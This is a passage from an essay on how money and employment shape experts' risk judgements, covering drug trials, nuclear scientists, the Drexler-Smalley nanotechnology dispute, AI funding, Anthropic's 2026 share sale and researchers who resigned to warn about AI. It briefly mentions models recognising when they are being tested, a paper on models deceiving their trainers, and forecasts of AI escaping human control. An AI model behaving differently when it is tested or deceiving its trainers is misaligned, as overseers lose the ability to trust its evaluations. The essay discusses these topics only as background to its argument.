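If 50 of every 100 independent studies favour a product, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 manufacturers' studies do. Even if bias explains the whole difference, 50 of those 64 would have favoured the product anyway. A reader should therefore discount a manufacturer's favourable result by roughly a fifth rather than ignore it.

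Bias may not explain the whole difference. A company has reason to pay for large trials mainly when earlier work suggests a drug will succeed, so the drugs it tests may do better because they are better. But this can't explain why the conclusions of manufacturers' studies match their results less often. If 90 of 100 independent studies drew conclusions that fitted their results, about 75 of 100 manufacturers' studies would. A better drug would improve the results as well as the conclusions, so somebody has probably described the data too favourably.

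The size of the effect varies between reviews. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, published in 2003, gave an odds ratio of 4.05, which is on a different scale from the 1.27. From the same baseline of 50 favourable studies in 100, it implies about 80. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found results favouring the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with only industry funding and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably high because doctors cite successes more than failures.

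### Choosing the question

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between manufacturers' studies and others in how patients were assigned to treatments or followed up, and the manufacturers' studies had better blinding. If those studies are biased, the standard checks of a trial's quality do not detect it.

Funders can influence research through their choice of question. A company can test its drug against a placebo instead of the best existing treatment, and truthfully report that the drug did better. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. It also describes a study of research sponsored by the food industry, in which 40 percent of projects concerned lack of exercise and 10 percent concerned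 highly processed food. Even if every project had been done well, together they would still have suggested that obesity depends mostly on exercise.

*The Science for Profit Model* describes companies paying for research that may be methodologically sound but whose focus guarantees a "safe" outcome for them. Choosing a convenient question in this way can do more damage than inventing data. Another laboratory can expose an invented result by repeating the experiment, but repeating a study of a convenient question produces the same answer and makes the literature look more solid.

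Both AI companies and safety groups can choose tests that are likely to support their views. A company can test whether its model refuses dangerous requests but not what the model does during a week of unsupervised work. A safety group can build an artificial situation in which a model is likely to misbehave, and accurately report that it did. A reader who checks only whether the experimenters were honest will miss the problem in both cases.

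How closely the funder is involved may matter too. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects* found that trials at high risk of influence from a commercial funder exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 12 percent on average, with a plausible range of 3 to 21 percent. According to the paper, the findings need confirmation because they differed from those of earlier work.

### Nuclear scientists and their employers

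Drug trials show how sponsorship is associated with published results, which can differ from what scientists believe. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about the risks of nuclear energy and nuclear waste. Scientists at universities and in state or local government tended to see greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, in private research laboratories or for the federal government. These differences remained after adjusting for field of research.

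Federal and state scientists were on opposite sides, although neither group profited from reactors. The federal government had to find a place for the country's nuclear waste, while state governments faced having to live with it, and Nevada was fighting a federal plan to bury it at Yucca Mountain. The split suggests that loyalty to an employer's mission can influence scientists' views even when they don't stand to profit, although people who trusted nuclear power may also have preferred federal jobs.

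The scientists' values also differed. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and they strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented. Willingness to impose such risks also varied with the type of employer. So some of the disagreement may not have been about facts. Two scientists could agree that the yearly chance of a leak is one in 10,000 but disagree about whether that risk is acceptable when the people living nearby had no say.

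*Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that worldviews and values influence scientists' opinions of risk as they do the public's, particularly when the scientists are working at the limits of their expertise. Values can also contribute to worry. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that some elite groups' fear of new technologies was partly a substitute for their criticisms of American society. If they were right, much of the disagreement about nuclear energy would have remained even without financial interests.

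A sample of about a thousand also makes modest differences statistically reliable. If the scientists had been divided into two equal groups, a gap of about six percentage points would have been reliable. The study is good evidence that employer and opinion are correlated, but not that employer is the main influence on opinion.

### Company money in AI research

Companies now employ much of the AI field. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company co-author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. Stanford University's AI Index, which covers a broader category of notable models, put industry's share at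 nearly 90 percent in 2024.

University researchers are an imperfect comparison group because some receive money from technology companies. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities for a 2021 paper that likened large technology companies' funding of academics to the tobacco industry's. More than half of the professors whose funding they could trace had received money from such companies. A single grant from ten years ago gives a professor only a weak financial stake, and professors whose funding they couldn't trace may have received less money from these companies.

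The financial stakes in nanotechnology are mostly public grants. Since 2001 the US government has put more than $45 billion into its National Nanotechnology Initiative, which has funded both developers of nanomaterials and the toxicologists who test them. In 2005 the programme spent about $1.2 billion, of which the government counted nearly $40 million as research on health, safety and the environment. Andrew Maynard, then at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, thought only about $11 million of that year's spending was highly relevant to risk. By either estimate, far more scientists had grants that depended on the promise of nanotechnology than had grants that depended on its dangers.

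### Staff shareholdings at Anthropic

Anthropic's share sale has made financial stakes in AI unusually visible. The company filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and trading began on 19 November at an offer price of $83 a share. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, according to the October filing, the co-founders held about 1.69 billion shares in total, roughly 10 percent of the company. At the offer price, each co-founder's stake was worth about $20 billion.

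Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, took the staff's holdings from the registration papers. Employees had about 1.8 billion options to buy shares, at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion shares' worth of other equity. The arithmetic at the offer price is:

1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) + 1.1 billion × $83 ≈ $235 billion

That is $44 million for each of about 5,300 employees, in line with Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (2026). The average is misleading because early staff own so much of the total. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees, just over half of the staff, have more than $10 million, so the typical employee has about $10 million or less.

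Both people who build AI and people who study its dangers hold these fortunes. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its safety research on the inner workings of its models, owns about 243 million shares, slightly more than the chief executive, Dario Amodei. A safety researcher with Anthropic shares gains if people believe that AI is dangerous enough to need safety research, and also if they believe that Anthropic can handle the danger.

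A large shareholding also gives an ordinary employee little financial reason to keep quiet to protect the share price. If an engineer with $10 million in shares gives a public warning that lowers the company's value by 0.01 percent, the engineer loses $1,000, while a co-founder with $20 billion in shares loses $2 million. An ordinary employee has more to fear from losing the job, any shares not yet earned and the goodwill of colleagues. Owning shares may still affect what a person wants to believe, as a few dollars did for the students in the lawsuit experiments.

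The co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, a share that ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) values at $112 billion. The pledge reduces their financial stake less than it seems to. Each co-founder would still keep about $4 billion, and Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026) reports that the company describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. Someone who plans to give a fortune to charity also has a reason to want it to be large, and may admit to that reason more readily than to greed.

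Anthropic treats financial interest as a possible source of bad judgement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that will choose most of the board and whose trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested". The co-founders, who have a financial stake in the company, will together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters that go to stockholders.

The sale also lets researchers study the effect of a financial stake. ABC News reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so researchers could survey them before and after that date. Since many could start selling at about the same time, the best comparison group might be employees of a rival that is still private.

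### What people who warn stand to gain

People who warn about AI depend on money and reputation too. Open Philanthropy has given several hundred million dollars for work on AI risk. If governments and donors became convinced that advanced AI was safe, many of the groups it supports would lose their purpose, and their staff would lose their reputation for being the first to foresee a disaster.

Some of this money comes from people who have invested in AI. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in the first funding round of the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety, led the round. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares to charity. If some of those gifts go to AI safety groups, the funding of organisations that warn about AI will depend on Anthropic's share price. It is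 hard to say how this would influence their positions, though it might discourage them from demanding that Anthropic close.

Books bring in money and attention. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a bestseller in 2025, as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a decade earlier. But the sums are small compared with company shares. An author who earned $3 a copy on 200,000 copies would make $600,000, less than 2 percent of the average stake at Anthropic. Sceptics also sell books, such as *AI Snake Oil* and *The AI Con*. Writers known for calling AI overrated have as much reputation to lose as those known for saying it will kill everyone.

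The usual reply is that people who want to be rich would not go into AI safety. This is a good reply for researchers with machine-learning skills, because AI companies would pay them far more than a charity does. It is weaker for philosophers, policy analysts and campaigners, many of whom could not get an AI company's salary. It doesn't apply to safety researchers inside the companies, who receive shares like their colleagues.

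Forgone pay is also better evidence of why people enter the field than of how their judgement changes afterwards. A programmer who gives up a high salary to work on extinction risk is probably sincere. Ten years later, that person's reputation, friendships and sense of having spent the decade well all depend on the risk being real. Bengio described the same pressure on researchers who had spent their careers making AI more capable.

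### Does alarm serve AI companies?

Some critics think that warnings of extinction benefit the companies that issue them. One argument is that the warnings advertise a company's products by implying that they are extremely powerful. The other is that the warnings lead to rules that established companies can afford to follow but small rivals can't. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, accused large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Two years later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation.

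If alarm attracted investors, a company's prospectus would be an obvious place to use it. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in its filing, played down the danger a good deal and tried to sound like a normal business. Mowshowitz is very worried about AI, so he may have a demanding standard for what counts as enough warning. But he also found that Anthropic presented AI that improves itself as central to its business plan. The company could advertise the power of its technology to investors without dwelling on the danger, which makes it less plausible that warnings about AI are a form of advertising.

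The companies' record on regulation is mixed. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. That threshold would have burdened the leading companies much more than small firms. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to resist strict AI laws, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

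These disagreements count against the idea that AI companies in general profit from alarm. They don't rule out that Anthropic does, because a company with a reputation for caution might gain from rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic holds that measures to slow the most advanced AI must apply across the industry, and it will not adopt most of them alone. Both a company that sincerely feared a race and one that wanted to look responsible without losing sales would take this position.

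Even if executives gain from alarm, that explains only what executives say. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The median estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction came from researchers who answered in private, with no customer or legislator to impress. Some people have also given up company shares in order to warn about the risks.

| Group | Main stakes | Where the stakes push |
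|---|---|---|
| AI company executives and founders | Very large shareholdings, control of the company | Towards seeing AI as powerful and its dangers as manageable; sometimes towards alarm, if it brings helpful rules |
| Other AI company researchers | Shares, salary, colleagues | The same, but with less to gain from any one public statement |
| Safety researchers at AI companies | Shares, and the importance of safety work | Towards seeing the danger as real but their employer as able to handle it |
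| University AI researchers | Company grants, students' jobs, the field's reputation | Mildly towards reassurance |
| AI safety charities and campaigners | Grants, donations, reputation | Towards alarm |
| Authors who warn, and authors who scoff | Book sales, reputation | Towards whichever view made them known |
| Developers of nanomaterials | Public grants, patents | Towards reassurance |
| Toxicologists of nanomaterials | Public grants | Towards calling the risks uncertain |

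### Changing minds or choosing people

None of these records shows whether money changed what experts believed or went to experts who already held those beliefs. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that funding experts who already hold a belief can mislead a whole field without corrupting anyone. Their main example is a medical disaster.

In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard warned that the drugs could make the irregularity worse, and his group judged them by whether patients lived. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged the drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks to measure instead of years. Drug companies funded the enthusiasts. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began more rigorous tests,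 the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a lot and became influential. The quicker measure became standard.

A large trial in 1989 then found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people or more. Yet Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with industry, so he could truthfully have denied that money had influenced him.

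Holman and Bruner also simulated a community of 20 researchers choosing between a drug that works 45 percent of the time and no treatment, which works 50 percent of the time. The researchers reason correctly from the evidence, but their methods differ, and some overstate the drug's success rate. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods overstate it by more than three percentage points. Those researchers then produce more data, which sways their colleagues, and they train more of the newcomers. The more the company spends, the less often the community settles on the right answer. If everyone starts with the same method, the company has nobody to pick and the effect disappears.

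Independent funding doesn't necessarily help. In the simulation, a public agency that rewarded the most productive researchers made matters worse, because the company's money had helped make them productive. Something similar could happen in AI research, where papers at leading conferences attract about three times as many citations when companies are involved. An agency that funds highly cited researchers will tend to reward those with company support. A foundation that hires only people who already fear extinction has the same effect in the opposite direction.

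The two processes are equally misleading to someone counting expert opinions, because in both cases money has made one view more common or more prominent than the evidence alone would have. The difference matters a great deal to someone judging a particular expert, who can find it by checking what the expert said before receiving the money. Holman and Bruner could do this with Morganroth because he had published his methods in 1978.

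The same check gives a mixed result for Anthropic's founders. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, five years before the company existed, so their shares cannot have caused their original worry. But the shares may have strengthened their belief that a company should build advanced AI anyway. Testing this would require comparing what they wrote about building advanced AI before 2021 with what they wrote afterwards, and doing the same for colleagues who shared their worry in 2016 and never owned any shares.

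## Case histories of people who warned and people who reassured

Joel Morganroth's early papers show that he held his views on heart drugs before any company paid him. We can check anyone with a dated public record in the same way, and many leading figures in the nanotechnology and AI disputes have one. Some of them also changed jobs, gained shares or gave them up, so we can see whether their opinions changed when their interests did.

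### Drexler and Joy

Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing and also warned about it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything by positioning molecules precisely. He wrote that they would end pollution, greatly extend life and open up the solar system. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) quotes a chapter of the book in which he warned that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines could endanger humanity and all other life.

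Drexler knew the proposal for molecular assemblers as well as anyone. He took a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology at MIT in 1991 and set out the physics in a technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992. But he worked with calculations and designs and had little experience of laboratory chemistry. Nobody had practical knowledge of building assemblers, since nobody had built one.

Drexler's reputation and the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded to prepare society for assemblers, both depended on people believing that assemblers were possible. His warnings did not threaten either one, because assemblers could be dangerous only if they were possible. He even used the danger to argue for research, writing that if other countries could abuse the technology, a failure to develop it would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament".

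Drexler's warnings changed. By 2003 he was describing desktop factories with conveyors and fixed machinery rather than "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that nobody needed to build machines that could replicate out of control, and that weapons built on purpose were the greater worry. This change suited his wish for government funding, but *Nanosystems* had described such factories in 1992, years before the federal nanotechnology programme existed.

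Bill Joy brought the danger to a much larger audience. He was the chief scientist and a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had written much of an influential version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil after a conference. A physicist then told him that electronics built from single molecules would soon be practical. Joy, who had assumed nanotechnology was far off, went back to *Engines of Creation* and was dismayed at how much of its section on dangers he had forgotten. He called for "relinquishment", by which he meant giving up some lines of research altogether.

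Brooks's complaint about outsiders applies fairly well to Joy. He knew computers well enough to judge how fast they would improve, but for molecular manufacturing he relied on Drexler. If Drexler was wrong about the chemistry, that part of Joy's warning was wrong too. Brown and Duguid, two writers on technology and organisations, raised a different objection. They called Joy an "awe-inspiring technologist" and no luddite, but compared his essay to forecasts from the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. They thought both kinds of forecast left out how society would respond, a subject on which an engineer has no special authority.

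Joy had no obvious financial reason to write the essay. As an executive at a company that sold computers, he had more to lose than to gain from a call to stop some kinds of research. In 2005 he became a partner at Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm, which gave him a direct interest in the success of new technologies. He was still warning about their misuse in 2006, though he talked mostly about pandemics.

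### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He worked on carbon nanotubes, co-founded a company to make them, and was a leading advocate of the US federal nanotechnology programme. He said in 2003 that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had been "the trigger event" for his interest in nanotechnology. But he wrote in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

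He began that article with a sum that explains why self-replication matters so much. An ounce or so of material contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms. An assembler that placed a billion atoms every second would need

6 × 10²³ / 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds ≈ 19 million years

to make it. An assembler that could copy itself every second, however, would have about a billion billion descendants after a minute, since 2⁶⁰ ≈ 10¹⁸, and together they could make the same ounce in less than a thousandth of a second. Both the promised abundance and the feared catastrophe need a vast number of assemblers, and copying is the obvious way to get them.

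Smalley then gave two reasons why an assembler could not work at all. The first was that its fingers would be too fat. In a chemical reaction, between 5 and 15 atoms near the site move in a coordinated way within about a nanometre. Controlling each of them would take many fingers, which would not fit into that space because they are themselves made of atoms. The second was that the fingers would be too sticky. An atom that bonds to a finger strongly enough to be picked up may not come off where the builder wants it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by the assembler advocates Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, points out that both are objections to building by positioning molecules and would apply equally to a machine that never copied itself.

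Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published that December with three further letters. He said he had never proposed fingers that control individual atoms. An assembler would bring a reactive molecule to the right place and let it react. The molecule's other atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing would need to hold them. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, build complicated molecules without fingers.

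Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he asked where the assembler would get one and how it would detect damage to it. He wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that living things can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He concluded that an assembler would either be a water-based form of life, with the same limits, or depend on a field of chemistry that nobody had discovered, and he asked for an explanation of that chemistry.

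Drexler replied that the new chemistry would be mechanical. Molecules in a flask collide at random, so a chemist relies on differences in their reactivity to get the right product. In the factory Drexler imagined, machinery would hold two molecules in the right alignment and push them together, preventing most unwanted reactions because the wrong molecules would never meet. He calculated that such steps could happen a million times a second with very few errors. If a step gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different conditions or a different target.

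In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing molecules together to get a particular reaction was like pushing a boy and a girl together to make them fall in love. He agreed that the molecules would react, but said it would usually be the wrong reaction, because the atoms have to move along a specific path through a space of many dimensions. He expected the reactions that would work reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

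Smalley and Drexler had each made a weak argument and a good one. Smalley's objection about fingers addressed something Drexler had not proposed. He was also wrong about water, since chemists had known from the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with only a trace of it. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a 2004 letter in which Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusion, but of none who would endorse the argument about water. Stickiness does not always prevent assembly either. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee at Cornell University used the tip of a microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to an iron atom.

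But Ho and Lee made one bond at a time on a surface near absolute zero, which is very far from factory production. Smalley's point about the short list was much stronger than his point about fingers. Drexler's evidence that a wide range of reactions would work came almost entirely from theory, and being free to choose another target helps him little if most targets fail. The Foresight Institute correctly treated Smalley's remark about enzymes as a concession, but he had conceded only a machine that could build little beyond "the meat and bone of biology".

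In the same letter, Smalley described a talk he had given to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston. They had written essays on why they were "nanogeeks", and nearly half of the 30 best assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. Most of the children were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to join him in "turning on the light".

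This is the deficit model applied to children, and it has no force as an argument about chemistry, because a frightening story can be true. It is also weak evidence that Drexler was the one who frightened them, since Michael Crichton's bestseller *Prey*, a thriller about murderous swarms of nanobots, had come out the year before. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, thought that Smalley's denial of both the promise and the danger would backfire, and Drexler warned that false reassurance would expose other scientists to a "destructive backlash". Both had an interest in saying so, but any reassurance that later proved wrong would have the same effect.

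Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law that required an independent review. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final law asked about "molecular self-assembly", which usually means molecules arranging themselves without machinery. A National Research Council committee held a workshop of experts in February 2005 and considered both. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), found that self-assembly could make simple materials and devices but probably not complex ones in quantity. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that Drexler's kind of manufacturing might eventually reach. It recommended funding researchers who could link theory to experiments.

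So the committee would not say that assemblers were impossible, as Smalley had, or that the physics was essentially settled, as Drexler had. Both men knew much more about their own part of the subject than Joy did, but both were more certain than the expert committee thought the evidence allowed. Smalley died in October 2005, before the review was published.

### Were the chemists protecting their funding?

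Smalley said openly that he was concerned about funding. Drexler quotes him as saying that "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the federal programme should go forward. Baum also reports that Smalley believed talk of dangers threatened public support.

Several scholars think the dispute was at least partly about who would control the field. In *The Visioneers* (2012), the historian Patrick McCray describes how scientists and officials who had benefited from the excitement Drexler created distanced themselves from him as federal money arrived and his ideas became an embarrassment. Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin (*Social Studies of Science*, 2011) treated the exchange as "boundary work", a sociologist's term for how people decide who counts as a member of a science. They argued that the magazine contributed to this by reducing a complicated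 set of uncertainties to a duel between two men. Drexler made a similar charge in his 2004 article "Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding", though he was writing about his own exclusion and was not a neutral source.

The timing fits this interpretation. Drexler's book fascinated Smalley in 1991, when there was no programme to protect. He published his objections ten years later, after the programme had begun and Joy had made the dangers of nanotechnology famous. But the timing also has an innocent explanation. Scientists seldom rebut ideas that few people are discussing, and by 2001 many people were discussing Drexler's.

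There is a good case that the dispute between Smalley and Drexler was about more than money, and could have been just as sharp without it. Smalley's best argument, about controlling reactions, is one a chemist would make about any such proposal, whoever was funding it. Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent, a historian of chemistry, argued in 2004 that the two sides had different ideas of what a machine is. Drexler thought of rigid parts that move as designed, as a mechanical engineer would, while chemists thought of molecules that bend, jostle and arrange themselves.

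It is also unclear whether scientists stood to gain financially by calling assemblers impossible. Promises of a new industrial revolution had helped to sell the programme to politicians, and Drexler had made the grandest promises. The physicist Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham had publicly criticised Drexler's approach. In 2008 he won about £1.7 million from a British research council to test whether a microscope could build structures atom by atom in the way Drexler's supporters proposed, which was more research money than he would have won by dismissing the idea.

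The need for funding probably explains Smalley's harsh public campaign against Drexler better than it explains his doubts about the chemistry. A survey in about 2002 of chemists with and without federal nanotechnology grants could have tested this, but nobody seems to have done one.

### Three winners of one prize

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. They know about as much about building AI as anyone alive. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, and LeCun says this is nonsense, so their disagreement can't be due to a lack of such knowledge.

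Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his small company for $44 million. In 2015 he told *The New Yorker* that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he carried on with the research, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He did not expect machines to reach human-level intelligence until 2070 at the earliest.

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about how soon AI could surpass human intelligence in early 2023, while still at Google. He had seen large language models explain why jokes were funny, and had come to think that digital minds had an advantage over biological ones. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it immediately by averaging their connection strengths, which human brains can't do. He left Google that May at the age of 75, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers without worrying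 about the effect on the company, which he thought had acted responsibly. By the end of 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent.

Hinton became worried before he gave up his stake, which suggests that the stake had not been hiding the danger from him. His employment seems to have affected mostly what he felt free to say. But at 75, with a fortune and a secure reputation, he had much less to lose than a younger colleague would. His remark about discovery also suggests that he had kept going more for the pleasure of the work than for the pay.

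Bengio changed his mind in the same months, without changing employer. He has spent most of his career at the University of Montreal, and the pressure he described was the wish to think well of his own work. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI with money from donors worried about the danger. He now has a financial and professional interest in alarm, but that interest can't have caused his change of mind, because he was already alarmed two years earlier.

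LeCun has been a professor at New York University since 2003, and he ran AI research at Facebook, now Meta, from the end of 2013. He has argued for years that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In his view, people have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and machines will have it only if someone builds it in. In 2023 he told the BBC that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". In 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that warnings that AI threatens humanity were "complete B.S.", and that current systems were less intelligent than a cat.

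He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds systems that learn how the physical world works. He still thought that language models were a dead end, and the new company promised systems that would be controllable and safe. The fact that he kept his opinions after leaving is weak evidence that Meta's money had not shaped them, because his new stake gives him much the same incentives as the old one. A founder who has raised about a billion dollars on the promise of safe machines would find it awkward to say publicly that machines may kill everyone. He also left little on record about the danger before he joined Facebook, when hardly anyone was asking, so we can't use the check that worked for Morganroth.

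Part of LeCun's record does suggest that he did not shape his opinions to suit his employer. While Meta was spending heavily on language models, LeCun, its best-known scientist, was telling audiences and students that these models would never lead to human-level intelligence. Like Brooks, he doubts both the promises and the dangers of the technology, and only his doubts about the dangers are good for business.

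The timing of these changes is more informative than the two-to-one split among the prizewinners. Three people are far too few to show what experts generally think, and these three are friends who have influenced one another for decades.

### Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo is the clearest example of someone who accepted a financial loss in order to speak. He studied philosophy and worked for organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI before joining OpenAI in 2022 to work on forecasting and governance. Brooks could fairly say that Kokotajlo knew little about building AI, but Kokotajlo knew the arguments about risk very well and could see what the company was doing.

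Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Departing staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and OpenAI's documents implied that anyone who refused could lose the shares they had already earned. He refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, or 85 percent of his family's net worth.

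Kokotajlo kept his vested shares. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released most former staff from their promises. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. Kokotajlo could not have counted on this when he refused, so his refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere, though not that his estimate of the danger was right. He told *The New York Times* that year that the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity was about 70 percent, far above the figures most AI researchers give.

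He was worried before he owned the shares, while he owned them and after he believed he had lost them. In 2025 he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might escape human control within a few years. It gave him a reputation that depends on the danger being real, which he did not have when he left OpenAI.

Other worried staff also left OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's roughly 30 researchers on the safety of human-level AI had resigned. Jan Leike, who had co-led one of its main safety teams, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat" at the company.

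### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon is a better counterexample to Brooks than Kokotajlo, because he built the models. He had worked for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

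Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills noted that researchers who had resigned earlier from other companies had presumably waited for their shares to vest. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, so he was speaking against that interest too.

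His inside position adds less to the warning than it might seem. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, and that he feared what competitive pressure would lead to, which outsiders can also reason about. He knew first-hand that models recognise when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work, but the companies publish that finding themselves.

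Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He did not resign. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the warning could complicate the share sale.

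Hubinger's statement put his job at less risk than the same words would have at most other companies. *I Agree With Jacob* (Paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post about the affair, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. An employee who voices a fear that the chief executive shares is unlikely to lose his job over it. Hubinger was also worried before he had a stake in the company. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he joined Anthropic, and in 2019 he co-wrote one of the best-known papers on how a model might deceive the people who train it.

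His colleague Samuel Marks said that among AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). If true, this is evidence against both Brooks's explanation and the reply about self-interest. Senior employees usually know more and own more shares, so under either account they should be less concerned. But Marks gave no figures, and he leads a safety team. At Anthropic, selection would produce the same pattern, because people who were already worried about AI founded the company, and the earliest employees are now the most senior.

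VandeHei and Allen also report the common reply that such warnings are hype. Coxon had anticipated it, writing that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives express more of it in private than in the press. If so, their public statements understate their fear. Outsiders can't check this, and VandeHei and Allen themselves call the warnings vague and impossible to validate.

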